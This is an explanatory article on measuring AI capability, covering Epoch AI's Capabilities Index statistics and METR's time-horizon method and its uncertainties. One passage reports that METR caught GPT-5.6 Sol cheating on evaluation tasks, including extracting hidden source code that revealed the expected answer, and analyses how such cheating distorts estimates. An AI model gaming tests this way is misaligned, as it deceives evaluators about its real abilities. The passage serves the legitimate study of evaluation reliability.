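The fit estimates a noise level, *s*, for each benchmark. If a benchmark's scores often disagree with the rest, its *s* is higher and it has less influence on the index. Doubling *s* cuts the information in a score to about a quarter. This weighting reduces the effect of erratic tests, but also of a careful test of a skill that the other benchmarks don't measure.

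The priors for capability and difficulty are flat and so wide that they have little effect. The priors for slopes and noise levels are hierarchical, so the fit uses all the benchmarks together to estimate how much these values usually vary. It then pulls each benchmark's estimates towards typical values, most strongly when the benchmark has few scores. This makes a new test with scores from only four models less likely to get an implausibly steep slope by chance.

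### Why the anchors have no uncertainty

During the Bayesian fit, no single model or benchmark fixes the scale. Instead, the difficulties must add up to 0 and the slopes must multiply to 1. Afterwards, Epoch AI converts each draw to the ECI scale separately, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at exactly 130 and GPT-5 at exactly 150 every time. Three imaginary draws show the effect:

| Draw | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (raw) | GPT-5 (raw) | New model (raw) | New model's ECI |
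|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.0 | 160 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 156 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 164 |

The anchors' ECI scores are fixed, so their intervals have zero width even though their raw values vary between draws. The uncertainty in those raw values appears in the other models' ECI scores instead. In draws 1 and 2, the new model has the same raw value, but its ECI differs by 4 points because the distance between the anchors has changed. An interval on the ECI scale therefore describes a model's position relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Models far above GPT-5 are especially sensitive to errors in the distance between these two anchors.

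Overlapping intervals are a poor guide to which of two leading models is better, because an error in the anchors moves both models' scores in the same direction and may not affect their order. An analyst can compare the models directly by counting how often one scores higher than the other across the draws. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

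The change of method moved scores by about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. Claude Fable 5.2, released a few days later, scored a record 174, which was 5 points above GPT-6 Astra. That lead is much larger than the revision's typical effect.

### Inclusion rules and perfect scores

To get an ECI, a model used to need scores on at least four benchmarks. It now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% after Epoch AI normalises them. A model with twelve scores, nine of them above 90%, would have qualified under the old rule but fails the new one because only three are in the required range. Once a model qualifies, the fit uses all its scores, including the extreme ones. The stricter rule excludes models whose ECIs would depend mainly on saturated or nearly impossible tests. It also means a very strong new model can't get an ECI until enough hard benchmarks are available.

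The beta distribution can't produce scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026) criticizes this adjustment in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

The capability estimate is sensitive to how a perfect score is recorded. On a single benchmark with a slope of 0.21 and a noise level of 0.1, a perfect score recorded as 99.9% is most consistent with a capability about 21 points above the benchmark's difficulty. If the same score is recorded as 99%, it is most consistent with a capability about 17 points above, so the estimate differs by about 4 points even though the model's answers are the same. In the full index, a model's other scores would reduce this effect. But leading models get the most perfect scores, so the choice of recorded value could affect the end of the trend more than the beginning.

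### Fits to individual questions

In educational testing, IRT usually gives each question its own difficulty and slope. The ECI treats a whole benchmark as one question. MMLU, for example, has about 16,000 questions, so a question-level fit would estimate about 32,000 parameters for it instead of two.

The average of many logistic curves isn't exactly logistic. If every question had a slope of 0.3 and their difficulties had a standard deviation of 10 ECI points, the benchmark's curve would have a slope of only about 0.14 at its midpoint and would flatten more gradually towards the ends. A question-level fit can represent this shape directly. It also makes better use of saturated benchmarks, because a few hard questions may still separate the leading models.

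Using whole-benchmark scores also makes the results depend on how benchmark makers group their questions. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same. The split would not change the results of a fit to individual questions.

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses scores on whole benchmarks because many publishers release only averages. Earlier researchers had applied item response theory to individual questions, but with fewer benchmarks and a narrower range of difficulty. The wider range is probably worth the loss of detail for tracking progress over several years, since a precise fit to a few recent tests could not place older models on the scale.

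Another independent project, *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), treated each reasoning-effort setting of a model as a separate test-taker. It says Epoch AI publishes one value per model, based on the model's best score on each benchmark. Separating the settings avoids combining their best results, but it made the data much sparser, with only 6% of the possible scores and about six per test-taker. The project also started each benchmark's curve at the score expected from guessing.

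### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic has its own version of the index, the AECI, which first appeared in its report on Claude Mythos Preview. According to the online reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's code and added its own benchmarks. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Private tests can be harder and less exposed to contamination than public ones, and they let Anthropic estimate a model's capability before release.

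The weakness is the small overlap between the internal and public scores. If only two models had been tested on both sets of benchmarks, and their public scores were 5 points apart with independent standard errors of 1.5 points each, the gap would have a standard error of 2.1 points, or about 40% of its size. The conversion between the internal and public scales would be uncertain by a similar proportion. Internal benchmarks could then rank Claude models accurately but leave the distances between them and other companies' models poorly determined. AECI values are therefore not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, even though both scales use similar numbers.

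Outsiders can't recalculate the AECI without the internal results. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* had to read the values off a chart because Anthropic had not published them as numbers. The set of tests also changes. Anthropic used 11 evaluations for its Claude Opus 4.8 estimate, compared with 25 for earlier launches, according to *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*. If the evaluations were independent and equally informative, this would make the standard error about 50% larger. All the values on the new chart had also shifted slightly, so analysts shouldn't combine them with values from earlier charts.

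## What a single capability scale assumes

A capability index such as the ECI assumes that one number is enough to summarise a model and that a point represents the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. Either assumption can fail without the other. Models might differ in a single ability that we could rank but not measure in equal units, or in several abilities that each had equal units.

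### How closely benchmarks agree

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. A rank correlation is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

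Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, which rank in the same order on almost any test. Suppose that among models released at the same time, mathematical and visual skill each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.2. If progress over several years adds shared variation with a standard deviation of 2 to both skills, the correlation across all the models is (4 + 0.2)/(4 + 1) = 0.84. A single number would then describe the years of progress well but be a poor guide to choosing between two current models.

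Principal component analysis shows how much of the variation in scores one number can capture. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models, then the sum that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. If every pair of *n* benchmarks has a correlation of *r*, and scores are rescaled to have the same spread on each benchmark, the first sum captures (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* of the variation. For 12 benchmarks with a correlation of 0.5, that is 54%.

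Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component of the data behind the ECI captured about half of the variation. All its weights were positive and fairly similar, so it resembles a general capability. Epoch AI compared the other components with ones from random data of the same shape, and only one came close to standing out. That component had positive weights for agentic tasks and negative weights for visual tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness".

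These shares are approximate because many scores were missing. Epoch AI filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models, which tends to smooth away a model's distinctive strengths and may exaggerate the general component. But the specialisation also appears without this step. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues found that on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, Claude models often scored higher than their overall capability predicted. On GeoBench, which uses images, Claude models often scored lower than predicted, while Gemini models tended to score higher.

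A strong general component has at least two possible explanations. Models may have one underlying ability that improves performance on everything, which Epoch AI calls the "deep" explanation. Or they may have many unrelated abilities that developers improve together because customers want them all, which it calls "contingent". Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases, but forecasts should differ. If the abilities are unrelated, general progress will last only as long as developers keep paying to improve each one. Epoch AI considers Claudiness weak evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

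Researchers also disagree about the number of underlying factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, which found three, with a study by Ilić that found one. The answer can depend on the units of the scores. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed open models' scores on 19 reasoning and language tasks. With raw scores, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. When the scores were converted to log-odds, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%.

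Kearns suspects that the dominant factor mostly reflected model size. But size explained about 47% of the factor's variation, and adjusting for it lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, so size can't fully account for the factor. Many of the models were also variants of the same few originals, so the sample is less informative than one with the same number of unrelated models.

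### Scales with several skills

Multidimensional item response theory gives each test-taker several abilities instead of one. With four skills, *θ*₁ to *θ*₄, the expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = *g* + (1 − *g*) × σ(*a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ + *a*₃*θ*₃ + *a*₄*θ*₄ − *d*)

Here σ is the logistic curve, *g* is the score from guessing and *d* is the benchmark's difficulty. The loadings, *a*₁ to *a*₄, determine how much each skill counts. Suppose model A has a mathematics skill of 2 and an agentic skill of 0, while model B has the reverse. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 1, no guessing, and a loading of 1 on mathematics and 0 on every other skill, A scores 73% and B scores 27%. If the benchmark loads on agentic skill instead, the scores swap. A one-dimensional fit to these scores would give both models the same capability and predict 50% in all four cases.

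People differ from AI models far more than AI models differ from one another, so including people is a severe test of a single scale. In *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people as test-takers to the statistical model behind the ECI. When the lab included every benchmark, the statistical model estimated that average people were more capable than experts with PhDs.

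This absurd result arose because average people had mostly taken common-sense tests and visual puzzles, which are easy for people but were hard for AI models, while experts had mostly taken difficult science tests, on which they made mistakes. The missing scores made the problem worse. When the lab assumed that experts would get full marks on tests that average people found easy, most expert groups again ranked above average people.

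To get a sensible order, the lab removed 8 of the 38 benchmarks, including the ones that people find easy and AI models find hard. On the original paper's scale, the human groups then had these capabilities:

| Group | Capability |
|---|---|
| Average people | 0.55 |
| Skilled people from other fields | 1.54 |
| Experts in the field | 2.54 |
| Committees of experts | 2.97 |
| Top performers | 4.53 |

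Experts were level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5 scored 2.81. But most groups had only two to four scores, and the lab had removed tests on which people do especially well, so the comparison applies only to technical questions with clear answers. A commenter objected that average people still have jobs, and the lab agreed that a model that matches experts on these tests can't necessarily replace them at work.

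The lab then built the four-skill model that treats each reasoning-effort setting as a separate test-taker. It named each skill after the benchmarks that depend almost entirely on that skill. The four skills are fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and performance on older question-answering tests. By late August 2026, leading AI models were above every human group in scientific knowledge and reasoning, but only around the level of skilled generalists in fluid intelligence and agentic capabilities. The lab drew no conclusions about the frontier from the older tests, because nobody had tested recent models on the ones that define that skill.

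The four-skill model predicted left-out scores much better than a one-dimensional model did. But the scores alone did not determine what the skills were, so repeated fits found different axes. The lab had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that a new release in a model family will probably improve on the last one, by more if the gap between releases is longer. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently, which moved some forecast dates by years. The second assumption also makes the four-skill model less suitable for detecting changes of pace, because it nudges estimates for poorly measured AI models towards a smooth trend.

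Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* separates skills more simply. It keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from its mathematics or software scores alone. The cybersecurity version takes its difficulties and slopes from a separate fit with 34 more benchmarks, because the general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests. These indices show which models are unusually strong in a field, but not which field is improving fastest, because Epoch AI rescales each index to the same two anchor models. If raw mathematical ability rose by 3 units between those two models and raw coding ability by 1, both would appear as a gain of 20 points.

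### What good predictions show

Knowing a few general abilities can make it much cheaper to test a model. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) collected 65 models' answers to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. It then used an item response model with one general ability that affects every question and two further abilities with their own loadings.

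They first fitted the difficulties and loadings of the questions to the answers of 55 models. The other ten models then answered questions one at a time, with a computer choosing each question based on the previous answers, a method called adaptive item selection. With a single ability, the most informative question is usually a steep one that the model has about a 50% chance of answering correctly. With several abilities, a question may be informative about one and useless for another, so the computer chose the question that would most reduce uncertainty in its predictions for the target tasks.

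After 16 questions, the predicted scores on 112 other tasks were off by less than 7 percentage points on average, and after 128 questions by less than 6. Choosing questions by their usefulness per token reduced the number of tokens needed to reach the 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000, because some informative questions have very short answers.

The 112 tasks were new only to the models under test. The method estimated the tasks' difficulty from the other 55 models' answers, so the result doesn't show that 16 questions would predict scores on a completely new benchmark. The main analysis also excluded reasoning models and used mostly short tasks. A small trial with one reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed no obvious loss of accuracy.

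The success with 16 questions is also weak evidence that models have several abilities, because a one-dimensional version was about equally accurate. Presumably, 16 answers reveal little beyond a model's general level. After 128 questions, the multidimensional version was more accurate on every task. A single factor still explained almost 70% of the variation in the answers, and up to three factors were larger than chance would produce. One number may therefore be enough to predict a model's average performance, but predicting its results on a particular subject takes more than one.

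Accurate predictions don't explain why abilities are correlated. The method would work equally well whether all 65 models had one underlying ability or their developers had improved many separate skills together. In the second case, its predictions could fail for a model from a developer with different priorities.

### Where equal units come from

According to Epoch AI, the ECI's scale is linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. In August 2026, Lewis argued that this equality comes from the model's assumptions. The analyst chooses a link function, which converts capability into an expected score. Choosing a logistic link makes a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark count as one unit and a rise from 27% to 88% count as three.

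Lewis compares the ECI to traditional IQ tests. Testers rank people by raw score and spread the ranks along a bell curve, so the steps from 85 to 100 and from 130 to 145 are equal by convention. No experiment has shown that they represent equal gains in intelligence.

People's impressions don't settle the matter. On the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 may have been twice as large as the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, yet many people found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later jump feel smaller, or that sparse data made the early estimates unreliable. Lewis's explanation is that the scale's units never measured impressiveness.

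Other link functions can fit the scores about as well, as Ho and colleagues found when they replaced the logistic curve with a straight line. The choice matters most near the top and bottom of a benchmark's score range. On the logistic curve, scores of 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% are equally spaced in capability. On the cumulative normal curve, the second and third gaps are only 0.91 and 0.80 times as large as the first. In chess, there are enough games to choose between these curves, and statisticians switched from the normal to the logistic because weaker players won more often than the normal curve predicted. Scores near the ends of AI benchmarks are too noisy for a similar test.

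Using many benchmarks of different difficulty reduces this problem, because most models then have some scores in the middle range, where the usual curves are nearly straight. Lewis accepts that changing the link function would leave the broad picture much the same. His more serious objection is to the assumption that all benchmark curves have the same shape and differ only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the data determine capability only up to a transformation that keeps the models in the same order but can stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others.

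Suppose a new model comes out each year, and its capability on scale *X* rises by 10 points every time. Scale *Y* is another way of numbering the same models:

*Y* = 130 + (*X* − 130)²/20

| Year | Expected benchmark score | Scale *X* | Gain | Scale *Y* | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 130 | | 130 | |
| 2 | 27% | 140 | 10 | 135 | 5 |
| 3 | 50% | 150 | 10 | 150 | 15 |
| 4 | 73% | 160 | 10 | 175 | 25 |
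| 5 | 88% | 170 | 10 | 210 | 35 |

Progress is steady on *X* and accelerates on *Y*. Both scales put the models in the same order, have anchors at 130 and 150, and predict the same scores. They differ only in the shape of the benchmark's curve, which is logistic on *X* but not on *Y*. An analyst who requires logistic curves will choose *X*, but the scores can't show that *X* is the true scale of capability.

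Lewis reports that ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' simple ranks, and offers this as evidence that the broad picture is robust. It is weak evidence that claims about acceleration are robust too. The values on *X* and *Y* in the table correlate at 0.96, yet the yearly gain is constant on one and grows sevenfold on the other.

Neither stricter nor looser models solve the problem. If every question had the same slope, as in the stricter Rasch model, a given gain in ability would add the same log-odds of success on all of them. This would give an interval scale, but it would measure the odds of answering these questions correctly, which may not rise in step with the skill people care about. The looser Mokken scaling lets the curves have different shapes, but it gives only an order.

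### Benchmarks that follow the models

Benchmark makers try to write tests that separate today's best models and leave room for the next few to score higher, so the tests change along with the models. Schools have a similar problem when they link tests for different ages to measure how much children learn. Depending on the method, the same children's learning can seem to speed up or slow down as they get older. Schools also have much better data, often with hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, whereas the ECI had about 50 benchmarks and 200 models when Lewis wrote.

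New tests can make a real acceleration look larger than it is. Suppose language and reasoning skills both improve by 5 points a year until 2024, after which language continues at 5 and reasoning rises to 15. An index that gives reasoning a weight of 20% speeds up from 5 to 7 points a year. If new benchmarks raise reasoning's weight to 60% in 2024, the index speeds up to 11 points a year instead. Two indices with the same change in weights would agree, but both would overstate the acceleration in the original mix of skills.

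Lewis found signs of such a change in the ECI's benchmarks. The slopes of benchmarks released since the start of 2024 were on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones, and about twice as steep without the penalty on extreme values that Epoch AI then used. He suspects a similar change in METR's time horizons. METR combined a set of very short software tasks with a set of longer ones, and models' total scores began to rise faster at about the point where they had finished the short tasks. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would seem to speed up at that point.

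But steeper slopes don't prove the index is wrong, because an item response model is supposed to adjust for them. It will do so correctly if the benchmarks still measure the same ability and their curves have the same shape. Some older benchmarks may also have shallow estimated slopes only because most of the AI models tested on them scored near the top or bottom. Lewis acknowledges both possibilities. He did not refit the index separately to older and newer benchmarks, because each fit would have less data and could miss a real change of pace.

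### Outside anchors

Measuring temperature once posed the same problem. Mercury and alcohol thermometers agreed at their calibration points but differed in between, because the liquids expand unevenly. Physicists later developed a theory of heat that gave them a scale independent of any liquid. AI researchers have no comparable theory of capability, so some connect the capability scale to quantities that people already understand.

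Ho and colleagues, for example, connected their scale to METR's time horizons with the formula time horizon = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58), where *C* is capability. The frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, which multiplies the time horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, each year. Linear growth in *C* therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. The formula predicts time horizons well, and anyone who cares about task length can use it without deciding which scale is linear in capability. But it can't confirm that the ECI's units are equal. METR also estimates time horizons with a logistic curve, so the two measures share that assumption.

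Lewis considers economic measures the least bad option, because a dollar has a meaning that an ECI point lacks. The amount customers pay for a better model reflects how much they value the improvement, which depends on competition and habits as well as on the model. Trends measured in dollars can also be unsafe to extrapolate. One commenter pointed out that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at the same pace, it would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

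### Trend claims that survive a change of scale

Some claims about progress hold on every scale that keeps the models in the same order:

| Claim | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| The new model is more capable than the old one | Yes |
| Open-weight models reach the frontier's level nine months later | Yes |
| One developer went from GPT-4's level to GPT-5's in half the time another took | Yes |
| The latest release was twice as big an advance as the one before | No |
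| Progress has been steady for three years | No |

The claims that still hold when the scale is stretched compare models at the same level of capability, or compare the time that different developers took to cover the same range. Stretching changes the length of that range equally for every developer. The other claims compare distances on different parts of the scale, which stretching can change by different amounts.

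We can also rule out very distorted scales. Lewis points out that people can often judge which of two gaps is larger if the difference is big enough. Hardly anyone would accept a scale on which a minor update to a leading model was a greater advance than everything before it. But these judgments can't rule out a transformation as mild as the change from *X* to *Y*.

A sudden change of pace depends less on the choice of scale than a gradual one. Epoch AI reports that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for other models. Suppose the pace had changed from 6 to 14 at a capability of 137, roughly the level of the first reasoning models. Around that point, each point on scale *X* equals 0.7 points on scale *Y*, so the pace on *Y* would change from 4.2 to 9.8, which is still a ratio of 2.3. Any smooth transformation preserves the ratio at the moment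 of the change, because it stretches the scale equally just before and just after. But analysts have to estimate the two paces over months or years, while capability is moving along the scale, so some of the difference could still come from uneven units. A scale that bends at 137, for instance because its benchmarks changed there, could produce the whole difference.

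## Human task time as a measuring unit

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This unit is easier to interpret than a point on the ECI, though people often misread it. A one-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for an hour, as METR (2026) explained in a January note on the method's limitations. Models usually finish tasks that take people an hour in much less time.

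### How METR calculates a time horizon

To measure a task's length, METR first times people doing it. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), about four software engineers typically attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If two people succeed, one in 1 hour and the other in 4, the task's length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

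Each model then attempts the same tasks, usually several times, and software marks every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* × log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes people *t* minutes. The number *α* sets the model's general level, and *β* is the amount by which the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. At a success rate of 50% the log-odds are zero, so the time horizon is

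*H* = 2^(*α*/*β*)

If a model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of 4-hour tasks, its log-odds of success fall from 1.39 to −1.39 over four doublings of task length, so *β* is 0.69. The 50% point is halfway, two doublings above 15 minutes, so the time horizon is 1 hour. The same curve predicts a success rate of 67% on half-hour tasks and 33% on two-hour tasks.

The right-hand side of the formula equals *β* × (log₂*H* − log₂*t*), which has the same form as the curve behind the ECI, slope × (capability − difficulty). Epoch AI infers the difficulties from the scores of AI models, while METR measures them by timing people. A task that no model can complete therefore has a definite position on METR's scale, whereas Epoch AI could infer only that it is very hard. However, METR has to pay for human timings, and its method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI.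 Epoch AI can use any benchmark with enough scores, even if nobody has timed people on it.

### Task sets and doubling times

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The original 170 tasks came from HCAST (mainly software tasks), RE-Bench (AI research tasks) and SWAA (a new set of very short software tasks). METR reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of around 50 minutes, and that the frontier time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or about 3.3-fold growth per year. Growth seemed to speed up in 2024, but only six data points supported this, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a later commentary.

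In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take people at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31, though METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31. The new tasks changed the recent trend:

| Models included | Doubling time, original version | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
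| Since 2023 | 165 days (95% interval 129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure barely moved, partly because METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. But for models since 2023, the measured growth rose from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year, even though both estimates covered mostly the same models. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It also changed its testing software, but this accounted for little of the difference.

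Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update on 20 November 2026. It added more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. This doubling time is between version 1.1's figures of 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024. Because the tasks and models differ, the three figures can't show whether growth has sped up or slowed down. Kinniment and colleagues also include another index, the MCI, and explain in an appendix how they model it.

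### Work that needs judgement

Some work that matters for AI research is hard to score automatically. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had also used rated conceptual arguments in September, as one of five tests of Claude Opus 5.5.

METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so the bar was presumably lower than practical usefulness. The ratings show improvement but have no unit, so an analyst can't compare the step from below the bar to above it with a doubling of the time horizon, or tell whether judgement is improving faster or slower than coding.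 METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

### Too few long tasks

As with benchmarks in the ECI, tasks far from a model's level give little information about it. If a model has a 12-hour horizon and the same slope as in the earlier example, a 45-minute task gives only about a fifth as much information as a 12-hour one, because the model would complete it about 94% of the time. The precision of the estimate therefore depends mainly on how many tasks are near the model's horizon. With *n* independent tasks of exactly that length and a known slope, the standard error is about 2/(*β*√*n*) doublings. For a model with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, this gives:

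| Tasks near the horizon | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.3 doublings | 8 to 19 hours |
| 20 | 0.6 doublings | 5 to 29 hours |
| 5 | 1.3 doublings | 2 to 69 hours |

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counted 19 software engineering tasks in METR's suite that would take people more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time and 4 reliably.

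METR calculates the interval by drawing random samples from its task families, tasks and runs, then refitting the curve to each sample. When a sample omits most of the tasks that Opus 4.6 failed, little limits how high the estimate can go, which makes the interval lopsided. Its upper end is 5.5 times the estimate, while the estimate is only 2.3 times the lower end. The interval spans 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the latest reported pace.

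Running the same tasks more often would help little, because a model tends to either complete a task every time or fail it every time. Nguyen and Fithian found identical results across all attempts in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent. Adding new tasks is more useful: when METR doubled the number of long tasks for version 1.1, the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

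With so few informative tasks, how evaluators treat cheating can also change the result. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR concluded that the measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated these attempts.

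For example, a model might attempt 20 tasks of the same length, solving 9 honestly, solving 4 by cheating and failing 7. Its success rate is 65% if the cheats count as successes and 45% if they count as failures. With a slope of 0.69, counting them as successes makes the estimated time horizon 2.3 times as long. Leaving out the four tasks would give 56%, but that assumes the model would have done as well on them without cheating as it did on the other 16. Running more tasks would not settle which treatment is right.

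### One model's level and the slope across models

Analysts can estimate the growth rate much more precisely than any one model's horizon. According to METR, the margin of error for a single model has usually been about a factor of two in each direction, or a standard error of half a doubling. If 12 models were spread evenly over three years and had independent errors of this size, the estimated growth rate would have a standard error of about 0.15 doublings a year. A doubling time of 4.3 months would then have a 95% interval of about 3.9 to 4.8 months.

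The models' time horizon estimates share some errors because every model attempts the same tasks. If every task took people twice as long as METR recorded, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results with uncertain human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

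METR's way of averaging human times also affects the level. In the example of people who took 1 hour and 4 hours, the ordinary average would be 2.5 hours instead of 2. METR estimates that using it would lengthen its human times by about the same proportion, 25%. METR also ignores failed attempts. If one person finishes a task in 2 hours and another gives up after 5, the recorded length is 2 hours. ErnestScribbler found that taking failures into account would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR leaves them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, so the best correction is probably smaller.

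Errors that grow with task length are more serious, because they change the slope of the trend. Suppose METR's times are right for 1-hour tasks, but experts estimate 16 hours for longer tasks that really take 8. A model family that progresses from the 1-hour tasks to the longer ones will appear to have gained four doublings instead of three. METR replies that its tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or about 13 doublings, so an error of one doubling hardly matters for the long-run trend. It matters much more when measuring a recent change of pace. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

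The opposite error is possible too. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest engineers, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short and the measured growth too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the published data and asked METR for more data.

### Tasks that differ from ordinary work

Even a precisely estimated slope on METR's tasks may be a poor guide to progress on other work. METR mostly writes tasks that current models can't do but might manage within a year or two. Like most benchmark tasks, they are self-contained and clearly defined, and in the first two versions software could score them. These traits make similar tasks easy to use in reinforcement learning.

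Time horizons differ greatly between fields. METR found that they were fairly similar in mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require a model to operate a computer by looking at the screen. In some fields, human time hardly predicts success. When METR tried its method on video understanding, it found only a low correlation between human time and model success. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should be a reasonable substitute for working time. METR's note does not explain this.

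In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projected time horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At a success rate of 80%, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam converted ECI scores into these horizons instead of using METR's direct measurements, so some of the gap could come from the conversion. A large gap is still plausible, because OpenAI reported that its models do worse on work assigned by employees than on METR's original tasks.

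If real work always had horizons 33 times shorter, and both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, real work would be about 18 months behind. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied, which is more serious for a trend. But four months is a short period, and employees may assign harder work as models improve, which would hold down the measured growth.

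### Success rates above 50%

METR notes that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. For the model with a one-hour horizon in the earlier example, the curve gives these lengths:

| Required success rate | Task length |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 15 minutes |
| 98% | 1.2 minutes |
| 99% | 36 seconds |

The choice of threshold therefore greatly changes the length of the horizon, but it need not change how fast the horizon grows. If all models have the same slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, and both double at the same rate. METR fits a separate slope for each model, but Nguyen and Fithian found that a shared slope predicted results on unseen tasks better by 11 of 12 measures, which suggests that the differences between the fitted slopes are largely noise.

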